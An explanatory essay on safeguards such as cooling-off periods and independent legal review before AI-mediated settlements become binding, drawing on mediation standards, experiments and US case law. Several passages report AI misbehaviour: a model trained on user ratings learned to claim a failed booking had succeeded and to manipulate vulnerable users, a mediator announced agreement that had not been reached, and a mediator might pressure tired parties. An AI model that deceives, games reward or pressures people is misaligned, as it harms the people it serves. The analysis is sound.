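# Independent legal review and cooling-off periods before AI-mediated agreements become binding

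## What happens between reaching terms and being bound by them?

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute negotiate but has no power to decide the matter for them. If it succeeds, it ends in a settlement agreement, a contract that closes the dispute, usually with one side giving up legal claims in return for money or promises. The parties can reach terms before they are bound by them, and there are established ways to put time between the two. They can write the terms down in a form they do not intend to be binding. They can set a cooling-off period, during which a party may still refuse or withdraw without penalty. Each party can also take the terms to a lawyer who acts for that party alone.

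These safeguards developed around human mediators. An AI mediator, software that conducts the conversation between the parties and proposes terms, can take two people from their first messages to a signature in one session, at any hour and sometimes within minutes. It is an open question how well these safeguards work at that speed, and whether they weaken the incentive to get a signature before the session closes.

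### What a mediator can and cannot do

UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on international trade law, drafted a Model Law on commercial mediation for states to copy into their own statutes. The Model Law defines mediation as a process in which the parties ask a third person to help them reach an amicable settlement, without giving that person authority to impose one. The Singapore Convention, a treaty on mediated settlements, uses nearly the same definition. Under the Model Law, a mediator may talk to each side separately and propose terms at any stage, but a proposal has no force until the parties adopt it.

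An arbitrator's decision is binding because the parties agreed beforehand to accept it, and a judge can rule against a defendant who never agreed to anything. In mediation, the consent that counts comes at the end, after the terms have been proposed. Usually nobody else has checked whether those terms are fair, so the conditions under which the parties agree matter a great deal.

The same test applies to AI systems. Software that bargains for a buyer against its suppliers is the buyer's agent, so the suppliers have no reason to expect it to be neutral. A system whose answer the parties must accept decides the case, even if its vendor calls it something else. The subject here is only AI that works between the parties and cannot impose an outcome on them.

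In practice, an AI's suggestion can come close to being a binding decision. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The human mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, got $275,000, and kept it to himself. Both sides agreed to accept the unknown number if they stayed deadlocked. If they had, ChatGPT would in effect have decided the case, but they went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000.

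Most AI tools in mediation still assist a human in this way. The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution in London surveyed 461 British civil and commercial mediators (CEDR, 2025). Of these, 59% had used AI in their practice, mostly for summarising documents and similar tasks, and none reported using it to deal directly with the parties. The discussion of signing and settling below therefore draws on human mediation, and applying it to an AI mediator is an inference.

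### Free and informed

Mediators call their governing principle self-determination. *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) defines it as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices" about both the process and the outcome. A mediator must not undermine it to get a higher settlement rate or a bigger fee. A proposed revision of Michigan's mediator standards, printed in the State Bar of Michigan's *Consideration of Alternative Dispute Resolution Section Proposals* (2026), keeps the definition almost word for word.

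A party's choice can be free but not informed, as when she is under no pressure but signs away something she does not know she has. The 2005 standards state that a mediator cannot personally ensure an informed choice, and should only, where appropriate, make the parties aware of how important it is to consult other professionals.

Welsh (2001) argued in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that parties' self-determination had already narrowed. In the version that inspired the American mediation movement of the 1970s, the parties spoke for themselves, chose the norms that mattered to them, came up with the options and decided whether to settle. Once courts adopted mediation, lawyers and mediators took over most of that work, and the parties mainly chose among options other people had created. An AI mediator that drafts the terms would leave a party in much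 the same position, exercising self-determination mainly by accepting or rejecting those terms.

### What a settlement gives up

In a hypothetical case, a tenant has a $2,400 claim against a property company. Late in the evening, an AI mediator offers her $900 to settle. The terms release all claims about the flat, including one for damp that she has not had assessed, and a button lets her sign at once.

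A release is a promise not to pursue the claims it covers, which can extend well beyond the original dispute. CEDR's *Model Settlement Agreement* (2023) provides for "full and final settlement of any causes of action whatsoever" that the parties have against each other, with a warning to include the clause only after a careful check for other outstanding claims. The company has a legitimate reason to want this clause, because it would like to pay once and face no further claims over the flat. The tenant may also benefit if the company gives up its own claims against her. But nobody has checked for other claims, and a check would probably reveal the damp.

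Broadly, such terms become a contract when the parties agree on them, each gives something, and they intend the result to be legally enforceable. The terms do not always have to be in writing. In Hong Kong, according to CLIC's *Mediated settlement agreement*, the mediation statute does not strictly require it, but most institutional rules make terms binding only once the parties have signed a written text. Under CEDR's *Model Mediation Agreement* (2023), terms are binding only once they are in writing and each party has agreed to them in writing, which can be done by email or electronic signature.

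Clicking a button can therefore count as a signature. UNCITRAL's rules for international commercial settlements accept an electronic method if it identifies the person, shows her intention, and is reliable enough for the purpose. The rules exclude disputes over consumer transactions, so they would probably not govern a tenancy, but they suggest how little formality the law may require.

### Four points in time

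The tenant's evening has four points on it.

1. **Terms proposed.** The $900 offer appears on the screen. She owes nothing and has given up nothing.
2. **Terms accepted in principle.** She types that she could live with $900. Under rules like CEDR's she can still change her mind.
3. **Signature.** She presses the button.
4. **Enforceability.** Either side can now ask a court to hold the other to the deal, and the company can answer any later claim about damp by producing the release.

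By default, an agreement becomes binding as soon as the parties sign it. An AI mediator can also leave almost no time between the offer and the signature. Independent legal review restores some time before signing, while a cooling-off period adds some between signing and being bound.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | If the tenant does nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (a written record of proposed terms, not meant to bind) | Records acceptance in principle and stops short of a binding signature | She keeps her claims |
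| Reflection period (a cooling-off period before signature) | Between acceptance in principle and signature | She keeps her claims |
| Revocation period (a cooling-off period after signature) | Between signature and the moment when withdrawal is no longer possible | The settlement stands and she loses the damp claim |
| Independent legal advice (from a lawyer who owes duties to her alone and has no stake in a settlement) | Best before signature; inside a revocation period at the latest | Depends on whether she has signed |

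The right-hand column matters most for someone who is tired or busy, or who does not open the follow-up email. A reflection period protects her even if she forgets about it, but to benefit from a revocation period she must remember it, understand it and act before it runs out. Legislatures have used both kinds of period for particular sorts of agreement.

Advice gives people information, while the other safeguards give them time, and advice is not much use without that time. A lawyer who sees the terms the next morning can still help a tenant who has not signed. If the tenant signed the night before and has no right to withdraw, the lawyer can mostly just explain what she agreed to. Time is also less useful without advice, because the tenant may come back on Thursday knowing no more about the damp than she did on Monday.

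Practitioners also use "memorandum of understanding" for a document that does bind, so the tenant could not tell from the title on her screen whether hers was binding. A practising mediator explains in The Mediator's *Settlement agreement* that a clear, signed and dated document is enforceable even under that title. In Holland & Knight's *Running With Scissors* (2019), American lawyers advise stating in the end-of-day memorandum that it is binding.

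### Why most people sign on the day

In commercial mediation, a pause before signature is the exception. CEDR's *Am I required to come to an agreement with the other party* tells prospective users that most parties who reach agreement sign that same day. This is consistent with the survey, in which mediators reported that 70% of their cases settled on the day of the mediation and another 17% shortly afterwards, so about four in five settlements came on the day. These figures are self-reported and exclude the courts' small-claims mediation service, which is probably the nearest human counterpart to the tenant's case.

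Signing gives the parties certainty and a result that either can enforce, and neither can reopen the price the next morning. CEDR allows a pause if both sides agree to one and the mediator keeps the mediation open, but warns of a small risk that the other party will withdraw the offer in the meantime.

Confidentiality further weakens an unsigned deal. Under the UNCITRAL rules, a party generally cannot tell a court that the other side was willing to accept the mediator's proposal. If the company withdraws before anyone signs, the tenant may have gained little from the evening's talks.

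Still, signing on the day is customary in a particular kind of mediation. The mediators in the survey spent about seven hours on a typical mediation day, after roughly six hours of reading and contact with the parties. CEDR's standard terms require each side to have a participant with authority to settle, and CEDR advises in its model settlement that each party's lawyer should draft or approve the text wherever possible. A company that signs the same day under those conditions has usually thought the decision through. An AI session can end in a same-day signature without any of the conditions that make it reasonable. A few of the surveyed mediators expected cooling-off periods to become more common in lower-value cases.

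Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), a family mediator should offer the parties time to reflect and tell them that an independent attorney ought to review any agreement before they sign it. In the standards, "should" means that a mediator may depart from the practice only for a very strong reason. A gap before signature is therefore compatible with mediation, although commercial practice mostly does without one.

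### Before she presses the button

The tenant would need to know what her $2,400 claim is really worth. Suppose, to keep it simple, that she would win either all of it or nothing. On money alone, $900 beats carrying on if

$$900 > p \times 2400 + D - c$$

where *p* is her chance of winning, *D* is what the damp claim is worth on average, and *c* is what it would cost her to pursue both. Leave out damp and costs, and the offer is a good one whenever her chance is below 37.5%. At 30%, for instance, the claim is worth $720 and she should probably take the $900. Now add a damp claim worth $500 on average. What she gives up comes to $1,220, and the same offer is $320 too low. At eleven at night she knows neither *p* nor *D*, and signing amounts to treating *D* as zero.

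A housing lawyer or a tenants' advice service could estimate *p*. For the damp, she first needs a surveyor to find the cause and the cost of repair, and then a lawyer to say whether the company is liable. The lawyer should also read the release. It might be narrowed to the $2,400 claim, leaving out the damp, which could matter more to her than another hundred dollars. She also needs to see when and how the company will pay, since a promise of $900 with no date is harder to enforce.

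The AI mediator is the wrong source for most of this, even if its answers are fluent and correct, because it does not represent her. Human mediators work under the same limit, and CEDR has the parties acknowledge in writing that the mediator gives no legal advice. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, the American Bar Association returned to the point in Opinion 518, issued in October 2025 with inexperienced and unrepresented parties particularly in mind. Bloomberg Law's *ABA Says Third Party Lawyer Mediators Must Be Credibly Neutral* reported that a lawyer who mediates must explain how a neutral's role differs from that of a lawyer with a client.

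The AI mediator could find out for her that same night whether the company will keep the $900 offer open until the end of the week. If the company commits to that, she loses very little by waiting.

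## Why would an AI mediator press for agreement before the session ends?

Suppose a company offers a tenant $900 at eleven at night. An AI mediator could ask the company to keep the offer open until the end of the week, or it could show the tenant the signature button immediately. What it does depends on its developers' instructions, the data they trained it on and the version they chose to keep. The developers might use a session-end reward, which counts a case as a success only if the parties agree before the session closes. An agreement that night then counts in full, while an adjournment until Friday counts the same as a breakdown.

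A reward for how a session ends can shape an AI mediator through its written instructions, through training on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, or through a company's choice between product versions based on resolution rate or speed. Some of these routes are better documented than others. At least one company describes its AI mediator as working towards settlement. Experiments outside mediation services show that training an AI on user approval can lead it to manipulate users. Companies advertise how many disputes they resolve, but there is little public information on how they choose between versions.

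### Instructions to reach agreement

Developers turn a general chatbot into a mediator largely by writing a prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts. Instructing the model to seek agreement can lead it to favour agreement before the session ends, even if the prompt doesn't mention time, because the model acts only while the conversation is running. What happens to the tenant on Thursday can't affect what the model writes on Monday night.

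One commercial example is Adri, an AI mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party first gives its side in a private chat. Adri then writes a settlement proposal for the parties to vote on, and can make up to 15 proposals over seven days. A mediation costs $299, and Renee Jackson, the founder, recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000. The company writes in its launch announcement, which has the same title (2026), that Adri "works tirelessly to move the parties toward a fair settlement".

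That is advertising, not a prompt, but it fits Jackson's description of Adri in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. Adri looks for terms both sides would accept and does no legal analysis. It would look for a figure acceptable to both the tenant and the company, without estimating her chance of winning the $2,400. Many human mediators work this way too, and Jackson says Adri's training covers mediators' ethical standards. So at least one deployed mediator probably has instructions that favour settlement, though there is no public evidence that they favour settling tonight over settling on Friday.

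In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested how an AI with instructions like these behaves with real people. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund and believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each side had also posted a bad review of the other, so they could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

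Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one recruited from the same website, and the rest had none. The AI mediator consisted of two GPT-5 models, a small one that decided after each message whether to step in and a larger one that wrote the mediator's messages. It was prompted to be neutral and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
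|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Significant fall in seller's negative emotion | Yes | No | No |
| Opportunities used to propose a trade-off | 38% | 7% | n/a |

The differences in the impasse rate were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53). But with about 50 disputes in each group, the gap of 10.7 percentage points between the AI and human mediators has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on settlement.

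The result for emotion was clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before the AI's messages to 0.18 just after. A language model assigned these scores, which agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear. A calmer seller may think more clearly, or may just stop objecting. According to Jackson, cooling emotions is useful in Adri's cases because anger often stalls negotiations.

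The AI's proposals also tended to be more complete. In one example, it offered two packages that each settled the refund and the reviews, and asked whether the parties would accept either. A human mediator in the same experiment told the parties only that both would have to compromise. A tired party can accept a finished package with one word. The AI also raised action and time more often than the humans did, which could have felt like pressure, but it asked more clarifying questions and did more active listening too. Hale and Gratch did not measure whether the sellers felt pushed.

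In the experiment, when the two sides cared about different things, sellers with an AI mediator got better deals than sellers with a human one, judged by the priorities they had stated beforehand (*p* = 0.04). The combined gain for both sides narrowly missed statistical significance. Unlike real mediators, those in the experiment could see how much each issue mattered to each side.

For the tenant, the main gap is that Hale and Gratch measured nothing after the session, so they do not know whether the sellers would have stood by their deals the next morning. Sellers restated their priorities straight after the task, and the new answers matched the old ones only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58. Some may have answered carelessly, or the bargaining may have changed what they cared about. Asking again two days later would have helped to tell which. The payments also discouraged leaving,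 because a seller who walked away lost any chance of a bonus of up to $3, whereas a tenant who walks away keeps her claim.

### Training on approval

Companies commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. They usually pay the raters, but there is growing interest in using ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. These ratings are free and plentiful, but users give them before seeing the consequences of the answers.

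Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this can lead. They had other language models play users and rate the replies of a small, safety-trained model, then trained it on those ratings over several rounds. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway. A real customer might give a good rating and not discover the lie until much later, at the airport.

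A mediated settlement has the same delay between the rating and the harm. If the AI tells the tenant to have the damp assessed first, the dispute stays open that evening and she may give it a poor rating. If she signs for $900, she may feel relieved and give it five stars, then discover in the winter what she gave up by signing the release. An AI mediator trained on those ratings could learn not to mention the damp. This is an inference from the booking experiment, since Williams and colleagues did not study mediation.

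Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations about personal problems in which as few as 2% of users were easy to influence and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. An AI mediator that behaved this way could have excellent average ratings while pressuring the few people least able to resist. Adding more safety training and using a second model to filter out bad conversations both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the problem.

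These results came from simulated users and a small model from 2024, and Williams and colleagues call parts of the set-up unrealistic. A milder case has since occurred in a deployed product. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a mediator, and flattering users is quite different from pressing a tenant to sign.

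There is direct evidence against this route for Adri, since Jackson told both LawNext and Mediation Magazine that the underlying models do not train on users' data. Adri could still inherit a tendency to please from those models, because they are general-purpose language models. Mediation Magazine notes that such models tend to be relentlessly upbeat about anyone's case, and Jackson is wary of giving parties a score for the strength of their claims. Her company also scores each of Adri's proposals against a quality rubric as it appears. A rubric that rewarded proposals that parties are likely to accept would bring back some of the same pressure, but the magazine does not list the rubric's criteria.

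### Training directly on resolution

Researchers have gone further and trained a mediator by rewarding it for resolving disputes. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) took 972 Chinese mediation cases from published books and turned them into dialogues. They used these to train a small model to pick one of 11 mediation strategies at each turn, while a larger model wrote the words. The system then practised on simulated parties. Another language model judged whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution, and this judgement set the reward. A dispute still open after 20 turns counted as a failure.

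Practice made the system much better at ending disputes, raising its success rate from 76.9% to 90.7% and cutting the average dialogue from 11.6 turns to 10.3. Wei and colleagues also measured how far each party moved from denying any responsibility towards explicitly accepting the outcome, but this score rose only slightly, from 0.967 to 0.989. They point out that the reward contained no explicit information about the parties' attitudes.

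They call one kind of failure "Short-cut Resolution", in which a mediator produces superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims. Their example is a dispute over two cats that attacked a woman walking her dog. In one version, the owner agrees after 14 turns to pay part of her medical costs, and she accepts. In the other, the mediator announces after 12 turns that both sides have agreed to compromise, although the owner has just accepted only partial responsibility and nobody has settled who pays what. Both versions earned the full reward of 1.0, so the reward did not distinguish a settled dispute from one that only sounded settled. The example does not show that training on this reward teaches a system to take the short cut, because the shorter dialogue came from ChatGPT, which had not been trained on it.

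### Choosing the version that closes more cases

A company can end up with a pushy AI mediator without training a model or intending the pressure. If it tests two prompts and keeps the one with the higher resolution rate, that prompt may make the mediator listen better, or it may make the mediator return to the offer whenever a party hesitates. The company can't tell which from the resolution rate alone.

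Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, could lead AI mediators across the field to press for agreement. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on a benchmark built from real public conflicts. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a simulator built from 330 Chinese civil disputes. Both use language models as the parties.

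| Benchmark | What counts as success | How time enters |
|---|---|---|
| SoCRATES | More agreement at the end than in the same dispute without a mediator | Talks stop after 100 turns; quick interventions score better |
| ProMediConv | A model judges the dispute resolved | 20-turn limit; fewer turns score better |
| AgentMediation | Every party chooses "Accept" at the end | Five rounds of bargaining by default |

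All of these measures stop when the dialogue does. In SoCRATES, the main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

$$\text{consensus gain} = \frac{S_{\text{med}} - S_{\text{unmed}}}{1 - S_{\text{unmed}}} \times 100$$

Here $S$ is the level of agreement at the end, from 0 to 1, with and without a mediator. If the parties would reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with help, the gain is 33, which is about what the strongest model achieved. Each simulated party has a private fallback in case the talks fail, which could be used to judge whether that party should have left, but the score does not use it. A mediator that helped the tenant see that $900 was too little would get a lower score.

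Scoring an AI mediator at the end of a session is a reasonable way to study how well it handles a conversation, since simulated parties don't reconsider the agreement the next day. It becomes a problem if a company treats the same score as evidence that a product is ready for real tenants.

Besides measuring acceptance, Chen and colleagues have a language model estimate the parties' satisfaction and the risk that the dispute will still go to court. When they instructed every party to be accommodating, acceptance rose from 82% to 97%, while satisfaction slipped from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. They call this surface-level consensus. The estimated risk of litigation fell from 24 to about 17, the lowest for any bargaining style they tried. People who give way rarely sue, so giving way can look like a good settlement even on a measure that covers what happens after the session. The satisfaction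 scores are rough, and the legal experts who checked them did not agree closely with one another.

The commercial figures come from companies that are selling a product. Levelheaded, a company in Denver, claims that its mediation service, Keel, resolved 81% of cases (997 of 1,237). Most of those cases come from work with human mediators, so the figure is weak evidence of what the AI does by itself. The company also reports one case that went from first contact to signature in four minutes. No outsider has audited these numbers, and a resolution rate doesn't measure how many agreements held or how many parties had seen a lawyer. The choice of figures does show which results the company thinks will attract customers, and it would be natural for the company to choose between product versions on the same basis.

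At Dyspute.ai, however, the one well-documented choice between versions added a safeguard in response to customer feedback. Adri's first test version had no human involved. Many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person somewhere in the process, so the company rebuilt the product and now sells it mainly to mediation providers who can step into a case. The next choices may be different, because the company's pilot programmes are only beginning to produce case data. Jackson hopes to show eventually that Adri works as well as a human mediator or better, and the settlement rate would be the easiest way to measure that.

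The human safeguard can also miss people who agree quickly. Providers get a dashboard that alerts them when, for example, a party has not engaged for three days. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that someone managing hundreds of cases can leave the smooth ones alone and step in where a case stalls. Silicon Flatirons' *Morgan Tregenza*, a profile of Levelheaded's founder, describes one mediator and the company's AI resolving hundreds of cases a year. The human's attention then goes to people who have not agreed. A tenant who accepts the first proposal within four minutes would look like the smoothest case, even though she may be the person who most needs a human to check on her.

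### What the services require before signature

Parties using Adri can sign electronically and pay through the platform. Neither the launch announcement nor the two articles based on interviews with Jackson mentions a compulsory wait or a lawyer's review before signature. The design allows time for both, because the first proposal is not binding and parties respond when it suits them. The tenant could wait overnight and call an advice service in the morning. But as far as these accounts show, both sides could also accept and sign on the first evening. A mediation provider that uses Adri could presumably add a delay to its own procedure.

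Keel's four-minute case cannot have included a meaningful wait before signature, and it left no realistic time for a lawyer to read the terms. The nearest thing to a published rule on legal advice comes from arbitration. Under the terms for the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center*, parties "should consult their own counsel" on legal questions and decisions that affect their interests. This is a recommendation, and a human arbitrator decides the case on that platform. None of this published material shows an AI mediation service requiring a delay or independent legal advice before signing.

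### Muscle mediation and the patient machine

Human mediators also sometimes pressure people to settle, a practice known in the trade as "muscle mediation". They may keep the parties in the room late into the evening, dwell on how badly a trial could go, or push one number repeatedly. They have a reason to do this, because courts may judge a mediation programme by its settlement rate and lawyers may choose a mediator known for closing cases. The 2005 model standards include a rule against chasing settlement rates and fees, which suggests that some mediators are tempted to do so.

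An AI mediator seems to lack these reasons to press for agreement. It earns no fee, has no career to protect and doesn't need to go home, so one might expect it to wait as long as the parties like. Adri, for example, can leave a proposal open overnight. The companies' income does not obviously depend on settlement either. Dyspute.ai charges a base price for each mediation, and Stanford Law School's index of legal-technology companies lists Levelheaded's revenue as coming from subscriptions and services.

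In Hale and Gratch's experiment, human mediators earned a base payment of $3.50, plus $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed. The AI mediator had no bonus, yet it proposed trade-offs more than five times as often per opportunity and stepped in slightly more often overall, at 7.1 times per dispute against 6.2 for the humans. The humans were novices who may not have known what to propose, so this is not a clean test of incentives, but it does show that a mediator can work hard for a deal without money at stake.

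The operator has a stake in agreement because it needs subscribers to renew and can advertise its resolution rate. The people who shape the AI's behavior may also judge it by sessions with a fixed limit, whether 20 turns in a benchmark or seven days on Adri. A human mediator who has pushed the same settlement all evening will eventually run out of energy, but software can make its fifteenth proposal as politely as its first, even when the tenant is tired.

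Operators could test fairly cheaply whether their own mediator has this problem. They could give it simulated cases like the tenant's, in which the company is willing to hold the offer until Friday and one claim needs an expert's opinion, and count how often the mediator suggests waiting before anyone asks.

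## Why is it hard to undo an unfair agreement afterwards?

If the tenant signs for $900 at eleven at night and regrets it in the winter, she can ask a court to set the settlement aside. If it does, she returns the $900 and gets back her claims, including the one for damp. But a judge won't set it aside just because it was a bad bargain. A settlement is a contract, so she needs a defence that would defeat any other contract, and she normally has to prove it herself. A legal system that let people sign whenever they like and relied on judges alone to undo unfair agreements would therefore leave some of those agreements in place.

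Most of the law below comes from American cases about human mediators and, in one case, a judge, so it applies to AI mediators only by analogy. ArbitralWomen, a network of women who work in dispute resolution, notes that no single body of American law governs mediated settlements, so how hard a settlement is to undo can vary by state.

### Duress, undue influence and unconscionability

Duress is, broadly, an improper threat that leaves someone no reasonable alternative to agreeing. The tenant would have to prove that there was a threat, that it was improper and that she signed because of it. California's version is narrower. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, Fleming (1966) explained for the state's Court of Appeal that duress covers the unlawful confinement of a person, a relative or property. A related ground, menace, covers threats of confinement or injury. Threatening legal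 action does not count unless the person making the threat knows the claim is false. The property company can therefore tell the tenant that it will fight her all the way to judgment. She also has an obvious alternative to signing, since she can close the app and keep her claims.

Undue influence is closer to what an AI mediator might do, because it requires neither a threat nor a lie. Fleming described it as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It combines unusual susceptibility in one person with excessive pressure from another, and the susceptibility can be temporary, as with exhaustion or grief. Parts of Fleming's opinion read as though an extreme amount of either would be enough. But in *Olam v. Congress Mortg. Co*, federal magistrate judge Brazil (1999) read California law as requiring both. The tenant may be able to show that she was tired, but on this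 reading she also has to show that someone put excessive pressure on her.

Before finding an agreement unconscionable, American courts generally look for a process that gave one party no meaningful choice and for terms that are unreasonably one-sided, and they usually want some of each. Australian judges put more weight on whether one side knowingly exploited the other's disadvantage, and in *Thorne v Kennedy* they set aside agreements that a woman had signed against her own lawyer's advice. To show that the process was unfair, the tenant could point to the late hour and to terms she had no part in drafting. The price would be harder to challenge, because on the earlier figures she got $900 for claims worth $1,220 on average, or about 74 cents on the dollar, which few judges would find shocking.

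### Seven signs of excessive persuasion

In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a Californian schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They said that they wanted to help him and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign at once. He signed a resignation. The criminal case failed the next month, but the district refused to take him back.

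Fleming rejected duress, because the district had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings. He also rejected mistake, because both sides knew the facts and had only guessed wrongly about what would happen next. A tenant who knows about the damp in her home but underestimates it might lose a claim of mistake for the same reason. Fleming allowed the claim of undue influence to proceed, without deciding whether Odorizzi's account was true, and listed seven signs that tend to accompany undue influence. No single sign is decisive, but several together can make persuasion excessive.

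| Sign | Would a delay remove it? | Would the tenant's own lawyer remove it? | Could an AI mediator display it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | Yes, if she can decide in the daytime | No | Yes, because it is available all night |
| Completing the deal in an unusual place | Partly, since she can choose where to sign | Partly, if she signs at the lawyer's office | Doubtful, as people often sign contracts on their phones |
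| Insistent demands to finish at once | Yes | Partly, since the lawyer can refuse for her | Yes, by returning to the offer whenever she hesitates |
| Extreme emphasis on the harm from delay | Yes, if the offer stays open | Partly, since the lawyer can test the warning | Yes, by stressing that the offer may disappear |
| Several persuaders against one person | No | Largely, because she is no longer alone | Possibly, if the company and the mediator push the same way |
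| No advisers on her side | Only if she uses the time to find one | Yes | Yes, in any session she attends alone |
| Statements that there is no time for advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, in words or through a countdown |

A delay with the offer held open would address four of the seven factors, and a lawyer would address most of the rest. Fleming's example of proper conduct combines the two. If the superintendent had called Odorizzi to his office during business hours a day or two later, told him he was free to consult a lawyer and given him the night to decide, a complaint about pressure would have been "extremely unlikely".

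The older cases in his opinion show how much pressure it took for a challenge to succeed. In one, a woman lay in hospital in a plaster cast while an agent spent two hours persuading her to release her injury claims for a small sum, and she signed to make him leave. In another, a property broker arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning with four other people and told her that an airport deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. The tenant also signed a release, and did so late at night, but the company would surely point out that she opened the app herself and could close it.

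### Fifteen hours of mediation

Donna Olam, who was 65, had defaulted on a $187,000 loan secured on two houses in San Francisco. On 9 September 1998, six days before the trial was due, she and the lender began mediation at about ten in the morning. Around ten that night, the lawyers and the mediator, Howard Herman, left to type up the terms, and everyone signed at about one in the morning. They called the document a memorandum of understanding, but it included the words "intended as a binding document itself". Olam telephoned the judge's chambers that afternoon, and she never signed the formal contract that was supposed to follow.

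She later testified that she had woken before five with a severe headache and had eaten only a cookie for dinner. By the end, she said, she was in too much pain to read the paper in front of her. She had sat alone all day while the others negotiated, and she signed because her lawyer half-nodded and she was afraid of losing both houses.

Brazil did not believe her. Herman and her own former lawyer testified that she had bargained throughout the day and had proposed a term that would let her buy one house back. She had appeared to read the document before signing, and had chatted in the car when Herman drove her home. Brazil found that she understood the terms. He added that she would have lost even if her account were accurate, because it showed weakness but no pressure. She herself testified that the lender's people had never spoken to her. Herman conceded that there was "an atmosphere in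 both rooms to get moving", but Brazil thought this was nowhere near enough. He enforced the settlement and scheduled a call to set the date by which she had to leave one of the houses.

Pressure from the mediator, which Olam never alleged, is a harder ground for cancelling an agreement. The California statute allows a party to cancel a contract for undue influence by the other party, or with the other party's connivance. Brazil thought it unclear whether pressure from a mediator would count, and he refused to extend the rule to pressure from a party's own lawyer. Pollack, a mediator, describes a Californian who tried that second argument after settling a dispute over his cypress trees. He sacked his lawyer and then accused him of duress, undue influence and fraud. She uses the story to show how difficult settlements are to escape. If an AI mediator pressured the tenant into agreeing, she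 might have to prove that the company was behind the pressure. Her argument would be stronger if the company had chosen the software and written its instructions.

The tenant might also argue that she trusted the AI. Olam carried the burden of proof partly because she and the lender had no confidential relationship, meaning one in which a person justifiably relies on another's good faith. Some developers try to create trust. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of an experimental settlement service describes giving the parties a short report and then a deeper analysis to establish credibility before the AI suggests a figure. The trust may be deserved, since in his tests on 12 past disputes the AI's figure always came within 10% of the real settlement, though only after he had refined the prompts, possibly on the same disputes. But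 the tenant's trust would be in the software, and a court might not count it against the company.

### Three or four minutes in court

In the Mijo family's case, in Hawaii, a judge held the settlement conference without a mediator. Roy and Kay Mijo, aged 73 and 69, had mortgaged their home to fund their son Warren's business, and the lender was foreclosing. On the Friday before the trial, the lawyers negotiated in the trial judge's chambers for nearly four hours while the family waited in the hallway. The lender offered to replace the old debt with a new loan of $82,500 at 10% interest. The judge told Warren that this was probably the best the family could get.

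Warren later testified that his parents first heard about the settlement "three or four minutes" before the judge asked them in open court whether they approved. Roy kept answering "Yeah" as the judge took him through the terms. Kay said she did "not quite" understand and asked why they had to pay more. After that she mostly nodded. The family then refused to sign the papers.

An intermediate appeal court found that the judge had made an implied threat that amounted to duress. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision and enforced the settlement in *Associates Financial Servs. v. Mijo* (1998). Chief Justice Moon held that a judge may assess a case and recommend settling it, even on the eve of trial. He presumed that the family's lawyer had kept them informed, found that the judge had also spoken briefly to the parties in chambers, and noted that none of the three had asked for more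 time. He took their answers in the courtroom as clear evidence of consent.

This result has some merit. The monthly payment fell from $1,476.90 to $343.75, though with a large balance due at the end. The trial judge also observed that the family had the weekend to back out before the jury arrived. But the lender's papers replaced a promise to "cancel" the old debt with a promise to "forgive" it, and the family argued that this could add more than $100,000 to their taxable income. Moon called the tax consequences speculative, and inessential to the agreement because nobody had raised them in the negotiations. A tax adviser with a few days to read the terms might have raised them. Similarly, the tenant could lose her damp claim without anyone having discussed it.

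An AI mediator could easily reproduce the courtroom questions by putting a box beside each term and asking the tenant to confirm that she understands it and that nobody is forcing her. Designers might add the boxes to protect people, and the boxes would make some people read more carefully. But in a later dispute, the company would present her ticks as proof that she had agreed freely.

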